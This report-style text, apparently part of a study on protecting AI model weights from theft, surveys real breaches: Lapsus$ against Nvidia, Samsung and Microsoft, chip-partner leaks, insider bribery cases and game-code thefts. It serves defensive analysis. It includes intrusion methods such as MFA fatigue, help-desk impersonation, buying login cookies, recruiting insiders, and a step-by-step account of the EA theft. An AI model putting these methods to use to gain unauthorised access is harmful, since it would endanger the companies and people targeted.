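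The attacker could not read customers' stored passwords. The Hacker News' *1Password Hacked, Customer Data and Source Code Stolen in GitHub Account Breach* (2026) quotes 1Password's explanation that only customers hold the keys to decrypt them. 1Password can leave the keys with customers because it never needs to read the passwords. An AI company can encrypt stored weights, but it has to keep access to the key because its computers must decrypt the weights to run the model.

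Short-lived tokens help less when the thief acts quickly. Help Net Security's *Week in review* cites a study by the security company Elastic of 27 infections with password-stealing malware, in which attackers logged in after an average of eight minutes. A token that expired after an hour would often still be valid by then, and an hour may be enough to clone many repositories. In the Nx attack, though, a one-hour expiry would have stopped the attackers from using the same token four days later.

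Old credentials that nobody cancels make theft easier. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (October 2026) described how attackers used a leaked master key for LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to AI models, to steal GitHub tokens and publish a malicious package.

Searching code for secrets limits what a thief can do after stealing the code, but it does not protect the code itself. The search also has to cover automated build systems, which hold their own credentials. In a campaign that began on 10 November 2026, an attacker used stolen GitHub credentials to put malware into tens of thousands of repositories. Help Net Security reports that the malware ran in more than 1,800 of them and sent their secrets to the attacker.

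Monitoring could have limited the copying. Sophos advises companies to check their logs for mass cloning, and Hsu thinks watching them would have prevented the attack through Nx. But to stop a theft that takes less than a day, a monitoring system has to block unusual copying automatically or alert someone who can respond within minutes. GitHub found the infected computer quickly compared with the other cases, but the thieves still stole thousands of repositories.

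## Chip and hardware files, and the Lapsus$ thefts from Nvidia and Samsung

Unlike a software company, which can keep its source code to itself, a chip company has to share many of its files, because it usually takes several firms to design, manufacture and sell a modern chip. Thieves can therefore look for the same file at more than one firm.

### What the files are and who holds them

Engineers at a chip designer such as Nvidia or AMD write a description of what the chip should do, in a language that resembles ordinary program code. Software then helps them turn the description into a layout, which shows where every transistor and wire goes on each layer of the chip. The description is text and fairly compact, while the layout of a large chip can take up hundreds of gigabytes.

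Many chip designers have no factories, so they send the layout to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others, such as Taiwan's TSMC. The foundry has its own secrets, above all its manufacturing recipes, which specify the order of the production steps and the machine settings.

A finished chip also needs firmware, the low-level code that starts a device and controls its parts, and a driver, which lets an operating system use the chip. Companies sign both with a secret key, and a thief who has the key can sign malware so that it looks genuine.

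| File | Who creates it | Who else often needs some of it |
|---|---|---|
| Design description | Chip designer | Firms that design parts of the chip, some large customers |
| Layout | Chip designer | Foundry |
| Manufacturing recipe | Foundry | Makers of the foundry's machines |
| Firmware | Chip designer and board maker | Firmware companies, server makers |
| Driver source code | Chip designer | Some software partners |
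| Board drawings and parts lists | Device designer | Contract manufacturers and parts suppliers |
| Signing key | The company that signs | Ideally nobody |

### Who Lapsus$ were

The most detailed public account of Lapsus$ is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The board was a panel of US officials and security specialists that studied major incidents. It gathered evidence from nearly 40 organisations and individuals, though some known victims declined to take part.

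Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members in April 2022, mostly in Britain and Brazil, and some were minors. The board received no evidence that they worked for a state. The group began by attacking South American targets in late 2021, then moved on to well-known international companies. It announced its thefts on a public Telegram channel, where tens of thousands of followers could vote on the next victim. Its members said they only wanted money, but researchers suspected they also wanted attention and amusement, and had political motives in some attacks on Brazilian institutions.

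Police arrested the group's most active members in March 2022, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Lanterman (2023) notes that a court later found an 18-year-old from Oxford to have been a member, and that he had leaked clips of an unreleased game while on bail. A judge then sent him to a secure hospital indefinitely.

### How they got in

Lapsus$ mostly logged in with other people's credentials. Microsoft, which tracked the group and was one of its victims, reports that members bought passwords and access tokens from other criminals, used password-stealing malware, and searched public code for exposed keys. They also offered employees money for access. Sometimes they collected the answers to common security questions, then called a company's help desk, pretended to be an employee, and asked for a new password.

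Multi-factor authentication stopped the thieves less often than one might expect. If a company sent login codes by text message, they could take over an employee's phone number by deceiving or breaking into the phone company. If employees approved logins on their phones, the thieves could send repeated requests, sometimes late at night, until someone approved one. A stolen access token let them skip the check.

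The phone-number method failed when Lapsus$ tried it on accounts belonging to FBI and Defense Department staff, because those accounts had extra protection.

Once inside, the thieves searched employees' files and messages for more powerful credentials. The board's examples include administrators' passwords in a spreadsheet, as at Sony, and keys to cloud systems in chat messages. One security company estimated that 40 to 60 percent of the group's intrusions involved weaknesses in Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many companies use to manage accounts. The security researchers the board consulted did not see the group use any previously unknown software flaws.

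The thieves also exploited contractors. In January 2022, one of them took over a support worker's computer at an outsourcing firm and used it to reach the internal tools of Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses. The board thinks the real targets were Okta's customers.

Microsoft says the thieves connected their own machine to the victim's private network, as a remote employee would, and downloaded files to it. They chose connection points near the victim so that the location would not raise an alarm. An egress limit would catch such a transfer only if it covered employees' remote connections, and that could be unpopular at a company whose engineers work with large files from home.

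The board's account covers several overlapping groups, and the board did not try to determine which of them carried out each attack. The account is good evidence of how such thieves work, but it does not establish how the attackers broke into Nvidia or Samsung.

### What they took from Nvidia

Nvidia discovered the intrusion on 23 February 2022 (Cybersecurity Dive, 2022). Three days later, Lapsus$ took responsibility and claimed to have copied more than 1 TB of data, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hacking group leaks Nvidia data following alleged ransomware attack*. The group also claimed to have been in Nvidia's systems for about a week.

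Those two claims are compatible, though that shows only that the theft was possible. Moving 1 TB in seven days takes an average of about 13 megabits per second, which is slower than many home internet connections.

The first batch Lapsus$ published was about 20 GB. The group said it contained source code and confidential material about the drivers for Nvidia's graphics chips. The Cyber Safety Review Board, citing Flashpoint, puts the total released at about 150 GB. The board's text does not name Nvidia, but the sources in its footnotes make the identification clear. The board doesn't explain how the 150 GB relates to the first 20 GB. The difference could come from later releases or from measuring the files after unpacking. Either way, the published total is about 15 percent of the terabyte the group claimed.

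In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*, Nvidia confirmed that the intruder had taken employee credentials and "some NVIDIA proprietary information from our systems". Nvidia did not give the volume, but its statement established that the files came from Nvidia and not from a supplier. The stolen material also included two certificates for signing software, which criminals later used to sign malware.

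Lapsus$ complained that Nvidia had broken into its machine and encrypted the stolen data. The group said Nvidia required any computer on its private network to accept remote management by the company, so connecting to the network had given Nvidia control of the machine. Nobody has confirmed this. If it is true, Nvidia's countermeasure worked as designed, but the thieves said they still had a backup of the data.

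*Nvidia Hacked*, an article in the chip industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, called the theft a national security disaster and argued that direct access to Nvidia's designs could help Chinese chip designers catch up much faster. That worry is reasonable for a complete set of design files, but it is less clear how much it applies to the files that became public, which Lapsus$ itself described mainly as driver material. A rival with a full design would still need a foundry able to make the chip.

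### What they took from Samsung and Microsoft

In early March 2022 Lapsus$ published about 190 GB of Samsung's files. Samsung confirmed a breach within days. It said the thieves had taken some source code for its Galaxy devices but no personal information about customers or employees.

Samsung did not confirm the volume, but the 190 GB figure is better supported than the terabyte claimed from Nvidia, because Lapsus$ put the files online and downloaders could measure them. The group said the collection included confidential code from Qualcomm, which makes chips for many of Samsung's phones. If so, it got Qualcomm's code by breaking into one of Qualcomm's customers.

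The group stole source code from Microsoft later that month. It published about 37 GB from more than 250 projects and said this included much of the code for the search engine Bing. Microsoft acknowledged the group's claim to have taken "portions of source code" but did not confirm an amount. It said the thieves had compromised a single account with limited access.

| Company | Claimed volume | Published volume | What the company confirmed |
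|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | More than 1 TB | About 20 GB at first, about 150 GB in total | Employee credentials and some proprietary information |
| Samsung | About 190 GB | About 190 GB | Some source code for Galaxy devices |
| Microsoft | About 37 GB | About 37 GB | One compromised account with limited access |

If Microsoft's description and the project count are both right, an account with "limited access" could still read more than 250 projects, which is the same problem as with GitHub's default settings.

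Microsoft was already investigating the account when Lapsus$ boasted publicly about the intrusion. The boast made the company act faster, and its staff interrupted the theft partway through. The board similarly describes the group as valuing speed over strategy and sometimes missing more valuable data. A thief who wanted to use the files, and had no audience to impress, would not have announced the intrusion.

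Microsoft also said that it does not rely on the secrecy of its code for security, and that reading the code therefore does not make its products easier to attack. That may be a sound policy for software, but it does little to help the owner of model weights, because the harm there is that someone else has a copy.

The three published collections add up to about 377 GB, roughly two fifths of the size of Kimi K2's files. The board's report also lists the theft and deletion of 50 TB from a government agency outside the US, and the theft of more than 10 petabytes (10,000 TB) from a telecommunications company. The list mixes press reports, attackers' claims and victims' disclosures, so it does not confirm these amounts. A connection of 10 gigabits per second, running continuously at full capacity, would need about three months to move 10 petabytes. The group had existed for barely longer than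 that when it became well known, and a transfer that large would be very hard to miss.

### What the board recommended

The board's main conclusion was that common forms of multi-factor authentication are not good enough. It urged companies to replace codes sent by text message or voice call with methods that resist deception, such as a physical security key that works only with the genuine website. Victims did better if they already used stronger authentication or quickly noticed suspicious account activity. The board also wanted companies to hold contractors to similar standards.

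This advice addresses the methods Lapsus$ used most, but some of those methods would still work. A security key does not stop an employee from selling access, and it may not help once malware has copied a login token from a computer that is already signed in. The board also worried that if a loose group that included teenagers could get into well-funded companies, those companies could hardly expect to do well against a state. That concern applies directly to model weights.

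### Files taken from partners

Lapsus$ got into Nvidia's and Samsung's own systems. In several other cases, the thieves took the files from another company that held them, or from a file store the owner had set up for its partners.

In August 2020, a Swiss software developer published about 20 GB of confidential Intel documents, firmware and tools that he said he had received from an anonymous source. Intel said the files appeared to come from its Resource and Design Center, a website for registered customers and partners, and that it believed someone with access had downloaded and shared them. But the anonymous source claimed to have found them on a poorly secured server. By either account, the thief did not need to enter the network where Intel's engineers design chips.

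A year later an extortion group called RansomExx attacked Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds circuit boards around other companies' chips. Wccftech's *GIGABYTE Hacked, Threatened With Dumping Of 112 GB* reproduces a note in which the group claimed to have downloaded 112 GB (about 121 billion bytes), including documents that Intel, AMD and the firmware company American Megatrends had supplied under confidentiality agreements. One of the sources named in the note seems to be a code server. Gigabyte said it had isolated the affected servers and told the police, but did not confirm the volume. Wccftech guessed that Nvidia's documents were probably in the collection too, because Gigabyte makes graphics cards with Nvidia chips.

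Apple lost drawings in the same way. In April 2021 the extortion group REvil published technical drawings of unreleased Apple laptops. It had taken them from Quanta, a Taiwanese manufacturer that assembles computers for Apple and others and needed the drawings to build the laptops. Quanta confirmed an attack on a small number of its servers.

MSI, another Taiwanese maker of boards and laptops, confirmed an attack in April 2023. The group responsible, Money Message, claimed to have stolen 1.5 TB, which would make this one of the larger hardware thefts, but MSI never confirmed that figure. The files that later appeared online included signing keys for MSI's firmware and keys connected with a security feature of Intel processors.

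The Dutch chip maker Nexperia confirmed in April 2024 that hackers had broken in the month before. NL Times' *Nijmegen chipmaker hit by ransomware attack; Hackers threatening to leak trade secrets* (2024) reports that the hackers claimed to have stolen hundreds of gigabytes, including folders on customers such as SpaceX, Apple and Huawei. They published dozens of documents, which the Dutch broadcaster RTL verified. These documents confirm the theft but give little evidence of its size. Bram Nauta, a professor of chip design, thought Nexperia's valuable knowledge was in how it produces its chips rather than in the chips themselves, which are fairly simple.

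The source of AMD's stolen graphics files is less clear. In December 2019, someone contacted the company and claimed to have files on its current and future graphics chips. Some of them appeared online, and AMD had GitHub remove copies. In March 2020, AMD acknowledged the theft of what it called test files and said they were not central to its competitiveness or security. The person behind the leak reportedly said the files came from a hacked computer. AMD has not said whose computer it was, so the files could have come from an employee or a partner.

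### Thieves who wanted to use the files

Some thieves in the chip industry kept quiet instead of demanding payment, and they took some of the industry's most valuable files.

In 2020 the Taiwanese security company CyCraft described a group it called Chimera, which had broken into at least seven Taiwanese chip firms over about two years. The intruders wanted chip designs, source code and software development kits. CyCraft suspected a link to China. The group often got in with valid credentials for the network that staff used for remote work, then disguised its tools as ordinary software.

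The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in 2023 that the same group had been inside the network of NXP, a large Dutch chip maker, from late 2017 until early 2020. The group returned regularly to look for new files, which it packed into encrypted archives and sent to ordinary cloud storage services. Investigators discovered the intrusion only after they studied an attack on the airline Transavia and found a connection to NXP. NXP said that the theft had caused no material damage.

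The Chimera case is the closest of these to the state-backed theft of weights that worries RAND's experts, but there is no reliable figure for how much the group took. The intruders had more than two years, which is ample time to move several terabytes slowly, and NRC reports that the intrusion was not discovered through NXP's own monitoring. But they chose what to copy from the designs they found, so the case does not show whether they moved a single file set as large as a frontier model.

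The theft from TSMC required no intrusion. Chen Li-ming had left the company for the Taiwanese branch of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese firm that supplies TSMC with machines. From the second half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information about TSMC's most advanced process, the 2-nanometre. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) reports that the information included secrets about the etching machines used in that process, and that Chen wanted to help Tokyo Electron win more orders from TSMC.

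Those involved photographed and reproduced the information. The court thought Chen mainly wanted to improve his own performance at work, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Taiwan court sentences ex Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (2026). Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the information had gone to third parties, but investigators found TSMC's secrets in the cloud storage of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese branch.

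TSMC noticed irregularities through an internal investigation and reported them to the authorities on 8 July 2025. In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison. Three former TSMC employees received two, three and six years, and a Tokyo Electron employee accused of destroying evidence received a suspended sentence. The court also fined Tokyo Electron's branch NT$150 million (more than US$4.5 million). The branch can avoid the fine by paying the same amount to TSMC and the treasury. The defendants could still appeal.

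Photographing a screen would probably evade monitoring of outbound data. This method works for a recipe because a few pages can be worth a great deal. It would not work for weights, because copying a 2 TB file would take 400 million photographs even if each one captured 5,000 bytes without an error.

### The claim about Nvidia in December 2026

Nvidia appeared on an extortion site again on 18 November 2026, when a group called The Gentlemen listed the company and set a deadline of 28 November. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA Faces Hack Claim From the Gentlemen Ransomware Gang* reports that the listing at first contained no files or other evidence, and that researchers have accused the group of exaggerating its victim count and recycling stolen data. Nvidia said it was investigating a possible breach at another company and had found no sign that its own systems were affected, according to TechRadar's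 *Nvidia confirms it is investigating possible third-party data breach* (2026). The group published samples after the deadline.

On 3 December another group, INC Ransom, claimed to have about 650 GB of Nvidia's files from projects between 2019 and 2026, and gave the company 21 days to respond. Infobae's *Un grupo de ransomware afirma haber robado 650 GB de datos* (2026) reported the next day that Nvidia had not confirmed the theft and nobody had independently verified it. INC Ransom says its intrusion is new, but it is not clear whether the files differ from those The Gentlemen claimed to have.

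The group published 25 screenshots. Cybernews' *Nvidia hit by hackers* describes them as showing parts lists, data centre configurations, component comparisons and manufacturing information. Some pages are marked as confidential to Nvidia. A researcher who examined the screenshots noticed references to Ingrasys, which supplies Nvidia with servers.

A reference to a supplier proves little by itself, since Nvidia's own documents would mention its suppliers too. The types of file on INC Ransom's list suggest more. They include requests for price quotations, server firmware and software covered by confidentiality agreements, which a company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips would need. Together with Nvidia's November statement, this makes a supplier the more likely source. But the list also mentions Nvidia's technology roadmap and joint projects with Meta and Oracle, and nobody has shown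 that Ingrasys was breached.

### Which files came from owners and which from partners

| Case | Whose files | Where the thieves got them |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2022 | Nvidia's | Nvidia |
| Samsung, 2022 | Samsung's, and reportedly Qualcomm's | Samsung |
| Microsoft, 2022 | Microsoft's | Microsoft |
| Chimera, 2017–2020 | NXP's and several Taiwanese firms' | The firms themselves |
| TSMC, 2023–2025 | TSMC's | TSMC staff, for a supplier |
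| Intel, 2020 | Intel's | Apparently Intel's website for partners |
| Gigabyte, 2021 | Reportedly Intel's, AMD's and American Megatrends' | Gigabyte |
| Quanta, 2021 | Apple's | Quanta |
| MSI, 2023 | MSI's, and keys for an Intel feature | MSI |
| Nexperia, 2024 | Nexperia's and its customers' | Nexperia |
| AMD, 2019–2020 | AMD's | Unknown |
| Nvidia, 2026 | Reportedly Nvidia's | Unconfirmed, possibly a supplier |

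Thieves generally had to get chip designs or manufacturing recipes from the owner or its staff. Partners lost board drawings, firmware and confidential documents, because those were the files they had been given for their part of the work. Dividing the files this way did not prevent theft, but it limited what a break-in at any one partner could expose.

Model weights are harder to divide. An outside company that runs a model on its own servers normally needs all the weights, so a thief who gets into those servers could take the finished product instead of one part of it.

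## Criminal groups that pay employees for access

Criminals can buy access from a willing employee instead of deceiving one. They have advertised publicly for such employees and approached others privately. In Brazil, an employee sold his login for a few thousand dollars, and the buyers used it to steal more than $100 million.

Most of the cases where the price of access is known involve money or customer records rather than films, code or designs. They are still relevant to model weights because a login bought from an employee can give access to large files as easily as to a payment system.

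### How the offer reaches an employee

Lapsus$, the group that stole files from Nvidia and Samsung, openly sought insiders from at least November 2021 (KrebsOnSecurity, 2022). On Reddit, one of its core members offered employees of the phone companies AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon up to $20,000 a week for "inside jobs". On 10 March 2022 the group advertised for people at Microsoft, Apple, IBM, the games company EA and several phone companies who would sell remote access to their employer's network (Security Affairs, *Lapsus$ Ransomware Group is hiring, it announced recruitment of insiders*). Lapsus$ published Microsoft's code later that month, but Microsoft did not say whether the group had bought the account it used.

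An advertisement like this costs almost nothing, and the group's Telegram channel grew to more than 45,000 subscribers. Employers could also read it, but they could not tell who replied.

The approach to a Tesla employee took much more effort. In July 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian, entered the United States on a tourist visa and contacted a Russian-speaking employee at Tesla's battery factory in Nevada. According to Electrek's *Tesla and FBI prevented $1 million ransomware hack at Gigafactory Nevada* (2020), the two met socially several times before Kriuchkov made his offer. He promised the employee $1 million to put malware into the company's network. His group planned to then copy data and demand a ransom, according to the Justice Department's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*. The employee told Tesla, which called the FBI. Kriuchkov pleaded guilty in March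 2021.

In *You'll never need to work again*, Joe Tidy, a BBC reporter who covers cybercrime, describes a message he received from a stranger in July 2025. The sender, who was called "Syndicate" and claimed to represent the extortion group Medusa, offered him 15 percent of any ransom in return for access to his computer.

In the Brazilian case, the criminals met their insider, João Nazareno Roque, in a bar in São Paulo. Roque was a junior developer at C&M Software, which connects smaller banks to the central bank's payment systems. Apura Cyber Intelligence (2025), a Brazilian security company, dates the meeting to March 2025.

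### What the employee sells

An employee's simplest option is to sell their password. If the company uses multi-factor authentication, they can also approve the login on their phone. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that recruited employees did both, and that some used their own access to carry out the criminals' instructions.

Roque first sold his login. Two weeks later he opened an account on a note-taking service to receive instructions, then began entering commands from his own computer, according to Brazilian press reports quoted in TechNadu's *Tragic Fall*. Changing a stolen password can shut out a thief, but it does not work if the employee is willing to hand over the new one.

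Criminals also pay for less than a login. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike confirmed that it had fired an insider who had shared pictures of his screen. Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, a newer extortion group, had posted the pictures and at first presented them as proof that it had hacked the company through a supplier's software, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Insider Helped Hackers Falsely Claim System Breach*. The group, which is the only source for the price, told reporters that it had paid $25,000 for screenshots and login cookies, small files that keep a browser signed in and can work like access tokens.

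Screenshots can reveal how a company builds its models, though they are useless for copying terabytes of weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some valuable techniques can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A bribed researcher could sell such techniques without moving a large file.

### What criminals pay

| Case | Person approached | What the criminals wanted | Price | Money at stake |
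|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2020 | Factory employee | Malware put into the network | $1 million offered, refused | A ransom of millions of dollars |
| Lapsus$ advertisements, 2021–2022 | Phone company staff | Control of customers' phone numbers | Up to $20,000 a week offered | – |
| Coinbase, 2025 | Overseas support agents | Customer data | – | $20 million ransom demanded, refused |
| C&M Software, 2025 | Junior developer | A login, then commands | R$15,000 (about $2,700) paid | R$540–800 million stolen |
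| BBC, 2025 | Reporter | Access to his computer | 15 percent of a ransom, later 25 percent, refused | A ransom in the "tens of millions", according to the gang |
| CrowdStrike, 2025 | Unspecified insider | Screenshots and login cookies | $25,000, according to the thieves | – |

A dash means that the cited reports give no figure. The offers are not directly comparable to the payments, because a criminal can promise $1 million without having it. A gang that offers a share of the ransom, as one did to Tidy, pays nothing if the attack fails, but the employee risks prison either way.

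Roque's payment is the best documented and also the smallest. According to CyberInsider, he received R$5,000 for his login and R$10,000 for later work, and the thieves took about R$800 million from six institutions. TechNadu puts the total at R$540 million, which is still 36,000 times what they paid him.

Roque's case shows that the price of access can depend on what one employee will accept and have almost nothing to do with the value of what the login opens. It does not establish R$15,000 as the going rate, because Roque may not have known how much his login was worth to the buyers, and other people may have turned them down first.

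The gap between the size of a bribe and the value of what it gives access to could be just as wide for model weights. The $1 million offered at Tesla is about 1.3 percent of the $78 million that OpenAI reportedly spent on training GPT-4. Well-paid AI researchers might want far more than a factory worker or a support agent, but a state could afford to pay it. RAND assumes that an ordinary operation by a leading state-backed group can have a budget of up to $10 million, which would cover ten $1 million offers.

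Criminals can also hire outsiders to deceive employees, which may be cheaper than bribing the employees. In February 2026 Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters advertised $500 to $1,000 for each successful call to a company's help desk, according to *Cybercrime gang recruits female voices to fool IT helpdesks* (2026). The group wanted women, apparently because help desk staff had learned to be suspicious of male callers. It supplied a script and screened applicants. The advertised prices do not show how many calls worked or whether anyone was paid.

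### Whether seniority matters

Nobody in the table is known to have been an executive or a senior engineer. Criminals have good reasons to approach junior employees first. Support staff are numerous and often poorly paid, and their job requires access to other people's accounts. Phone company employees could transfer the phone numbers that Lapsus$ wanted to take over.

Outsourcing adds to the problem. The Cyber Safety Review Board points out that a support contractor can give a criminal a way into several of its clients. A client may know little about the contractor's employees who have access to its systems, and those employees may feel little loyalty to the client.

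In *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), the US cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said that criminals had bribed a group of its overseas support agents to copy customers' account data. The criminals wanted the data, the company said, to trick those customers into sending them money. Fortune (2025) calculates that the theft affected fewer than 80,000 people and reports that Coinbase expected it to cost between $180 million and $400 million.

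An employee's value to a criminal group depends on what their account can open, which does not always match their rank. A fairly junior engineer who maintains an AI company's storage system might be able to copy all of the weights, while a support agent should have no way to read them. Even an account without access to the weights could help the group get into one with more access.

### How bribes come to light

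The Tesla employee reported the offer. The BBC case is public because the gang happened to pick a journalist who covers cybercrime. The Coinbase thieves demanded a ransom, and the buyers of CrowdStrike's screenshots posted them on Telegram. The bribe at C&M Software went undiscovered for about three months, from March, when Roque sold his login, until 30 June, when the thieves emptied the banks' reserves.

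This makes the known cases a poor guide to how often bribery works. Employees who ignore an offer may never mention it, and those who accept have every reason to keep quiet, so nobody can calculate a success rate. According to Dataconomy (2025), the gang that approached Tidy claimed to have made deals with insiders before, but it was trying to win his trust. Rapid7's *When the Call Comes from Inside* (2025) also argues that the approach was not an isolated case, but Rapid7 sells security services and has an interest in the threat looking common.

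Successful bribes by buyers who keep quiet are probably the most underrepresented among known cases. The thefts at Coinbase and C&M Software came to light because the criminals wanted money from the victims. Someone who paid for a copy of the weights and ran them privately would not demand a ransom or take money from the victim's accounts. RAND (2024) gives the example of Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. Cuba recruited her through her political views, not with money, but her case shows how long an insider can go undetected when the recruiter wants secrecy.

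### What RAND says about bribery and weights

RAND includes "bribes and cooperation" among its 38 ways of getting at model weights. Its experts scored each one from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to succeed for different types of attacker. They gave bribery a 4, or a 60 to 80 percent chance, for both criminal syndicates and ordinary state operations. It got a 5, or more than 80 percent, for the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and a 1, or at most 20 percent, for amateurs and opportunistic professionals.

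A bribe counts as a success in these scores if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker never gets them. The scores assume an average technology company with only basic security, and they describe the most capable attacker in each group. They are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed more about bribery and similar methods than about ordinary hacking. The score of 4 therefore supports the view that criminals could probably buy a useful foothold at a poorly protected company, but it is little help in estimating the chance of stealing weights from a well-protected one.

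RAND also explains why loyalty is weaker protection than it seems. A recruiter can lie about who they are and what they want, and can tailor the story to the employee. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might be told that the leak will slow it down. Others may not realise they are taking a bribe, because the recruiter pays them to "try out" a new product. A recruiter can also start by asking for a small favour and then threaten to expose the employee unless they do more.

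### Which countermeasures have evidence behind them

The Tesla case is the clearest success, and it depended on an employee who came forward. RAND recommends a programme for reporting security risks at the third of its five security levels and above, the third being the lowest level meant to stop insiders. That seems sensible, since reporting should be easy and should not get an honest employee into trouble. But we can't tell from one refusal how much a formal programme helps, and this employee might have reported the offer anyway.

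An attack may continue after an employee turns down a bribe. When Tidy stalled, the gang flooded his phone with login requests, according to TechRadar. An employee who reports an offer may therefore need extra account protection immediately.

Narrow permissions limited the harm at Coinbase. The bribed agents could not reach passwords, customers' funds or the private keys that control those funds, although the stolen customer data still caused a great deal of damage. The equivalent at an AI company would be to let most staff use a model without being able to read its weights.

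None of the cases tests two-person approval, in which a second employee has to agree before anyone can copy the files. A simple calculation shows what it could achieve. Suppose again that 50 employees have full access and that each has a 2 percent chance of leaking the weights. The chance that at least one of them would do so is about 64 percent. If a copy takes two willing employees, the chance that the team contains at least two is:

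1 − 0.98^50 − (50 × 0.02 × 0.98^49) ≈ 0.26

The two subtractions remove the chance that nobody is willing and the chance that exactly one person is. That leaves a 26 percent chance that at least two people are willing, which is still high. In a team of ten it would be only 1.6 percent, so two-person approval works much better if the company also gives fewer people access. The calculation assumes that honest approvers check each request properly and that no administrator can bypass the rule.

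Cancelling an insider's access quickly may have helped CrowdStrike. BeyondMachines' *CrowdStrike fires employee being caught sharing screenshots with Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters gang* reports that the company had shut off the insider's access before the group allegedly received the login cookies. The group then offered $50,000 to any other CrowdStrike employee who would help, according to the same report. If both details are right, the first bribe bought the group little it could use, but the group still tried again.

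An insider-threat programme combines measures like these with monitoring of how staff use their access. In 2024 RAND listed such programmes among the urgent steps that frontier AI companies had not yet fully taken. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it was investing in "insider threat safeguards" for its unreleased weights, VentureBeat reports. RAND's recommendation rests on expert judgement and OpenAI's statement describes spending, so neither measures how much these programmes reduce the number of employees who accept bribes or what those employees take.

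## Video game code from Half-Life 2 to Grand Theft Auto VI

Thieves have been stealing unreleased games for more than twenty years, usually without bribing anyone. In one case, the thieves say they paid $10 for their initial access. Games resemble model weights more than most source code does, because a game in development consists largely of big data files that staff copy every day.

### What a studio has to share

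A big-budget game can take hundreds or thousands of people several years to make. Rockstar Games, which makes the Grand Theft Auto series, has studios in Britain, the United States, Canada and India. Programmers write the source code while artists produce characters, scenery and sound. They all need to see how the pieces fit together, so the studio's computers regularly combine the latest code and art into a build, a playable version of the game.

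Many studios keep code and art in Perforce, which handles large art files better than Git. It normally gives each user the current files and leaves the history on a central server. A thief with one working account can still download the newest version of everything that account can read.

Studios share builds more widely than source files. They often send builds to outside firms that test or translate the game, and to console makers, who check it before release. A stolen build shows what the game looks like but doesn't include code that programmers can easily read or change. Model weights are closer to a build than to source code in this respect, since a thief can run them without understanding how they work.

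Staff in different countries coordinate much of this work through chat programs such as Slack. An intruder who gets into the chat can read about the company's systems and ask colleagues for help.

### Half-Life 2 and Nintendo

In 2003 the American studio Valve was working on *Half-Life 2*, an eagerly awaited game. On 2 October Valve's head, Gabe Newell, told fans that someone had been reading his email since about 11 September and had copied the game's source code around 19 September. The code was already on the internet. Valve had also found programs that recorded employees' keystrokes, and Newell suspected that they had been installed through a flaw in Microsoft's email software.

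Newell had noticed his computer behaving strangely. He searched it for malware, found none, and reinstalled everything. So Valve had a warning before the copying but did not realise what it meant.

The intruder was Axel Gembe, a young German who later said he was a fan and wanted to learn more about the game. By his account, he got in through a poorly protected account, had access for months, and did not publish the code himself. In 2004 he confessed to Newell by email and asked for a job. Valve interviewed him by telephone as part of a plan with the FBI to lure him to the United States, but German police arrested him first. A German court gave him two years' probation in 2006. Even after the conviction, there is some doubt about how he got in, because Newell's explanation was a guess and Gembe had reasons to slant his account.

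Neither man gave a size for the stolen code. Valve had planned to release the game in September 2003 but didn't release it until November 2004. The leaked files suggested that the game had been far from finished anyway.

The people who broke into Nintendo also seem to have been motivated more by curiosity than by money. Zammis Clark, a British security researcher, got into the company's game development servers in March 2018 and took more than 2,000 usernames and passwords. Nintendo, which discovered the intrusion that May, estimated the damage at £700,000 to £1.4 million. In 2019 a London court gave Clark a suspended sentence. Ryan Hernandez, a Californian, stole an employee's credentials with a deceptive message in 2016, when he was still a minor, and broke into Nintendo's servers in 2018 and 2019. A US court sentenced him to three years in prison, partly for an unrelated crime.

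From 2018 to 2020, anonymous users published batches of Nintendo's files, including source code for games from the 1990s and technical documents for the Wii console. Many people suspect that some of the files came from Clark's intrusion or from a company that had helped Nintendo develop the Wii. Nobody has confirmed either source, and there is no reliable figure for the total size of the files.

### CD Projekt Red

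In February 2021 the Polish studio CD Projekt Red found that intruders had encrypted some of its computers and left a ransom note. The intruders claimed to have copied the source code of four games from its Perforce server, including *Cyberpunk 2077* and an unreleased version of *The Witcher 3*, along with legal, accounting and personnel files. The studio published the note, refused to pay, and restored its systems from backups.

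In June the studio acknowledged that stolen data was circulating online. A criminal site had listed a collection of more than 350 GB, but the studio never confirmed the amount of data or explained how the intruders got in.

### Electronic Arts, step by step

The theft from Electronic Arts (EA), the American publisher of the FIFA football games, came to light in June 2021. The thieves explained to Vice how they had done it:

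1. They bought a stolen login cookie for $10. It let them into EA's Slack as an employee, without a password.
2. They wrote to IT support in the chat, claiming to have lost their phone at a party.
3. They asked for a multi-factor authentication token, which would let them log in to EA's corporate network. They said this worked twice.
4. Inside the network they found a service that developers used to turn code into playable games. Gizmodo Australia calls it a "hub".
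5. They created a virtual machine there (a simulated computer running on EA's own hardware), which showed them more of the network.
6. They then reached the source code and downloaded it.

The cookie gave the thieves access only to the chat. The decisive step was using an employee's chat account to ask IT support for help. Support staff at a company this size probably deal with lost phones all the time. If they had called the employee's manager or asked to see the employee on video, the thieves might have got no further. Lapsus$ later used similar tricks on help desks.

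EA also let its developers create new machines inside its network. This is a normal convenience for software developers, and AI researchers need something similar to run experiments. An intruder can use it to set up a working computer that other systems may trust because it is inside the network.

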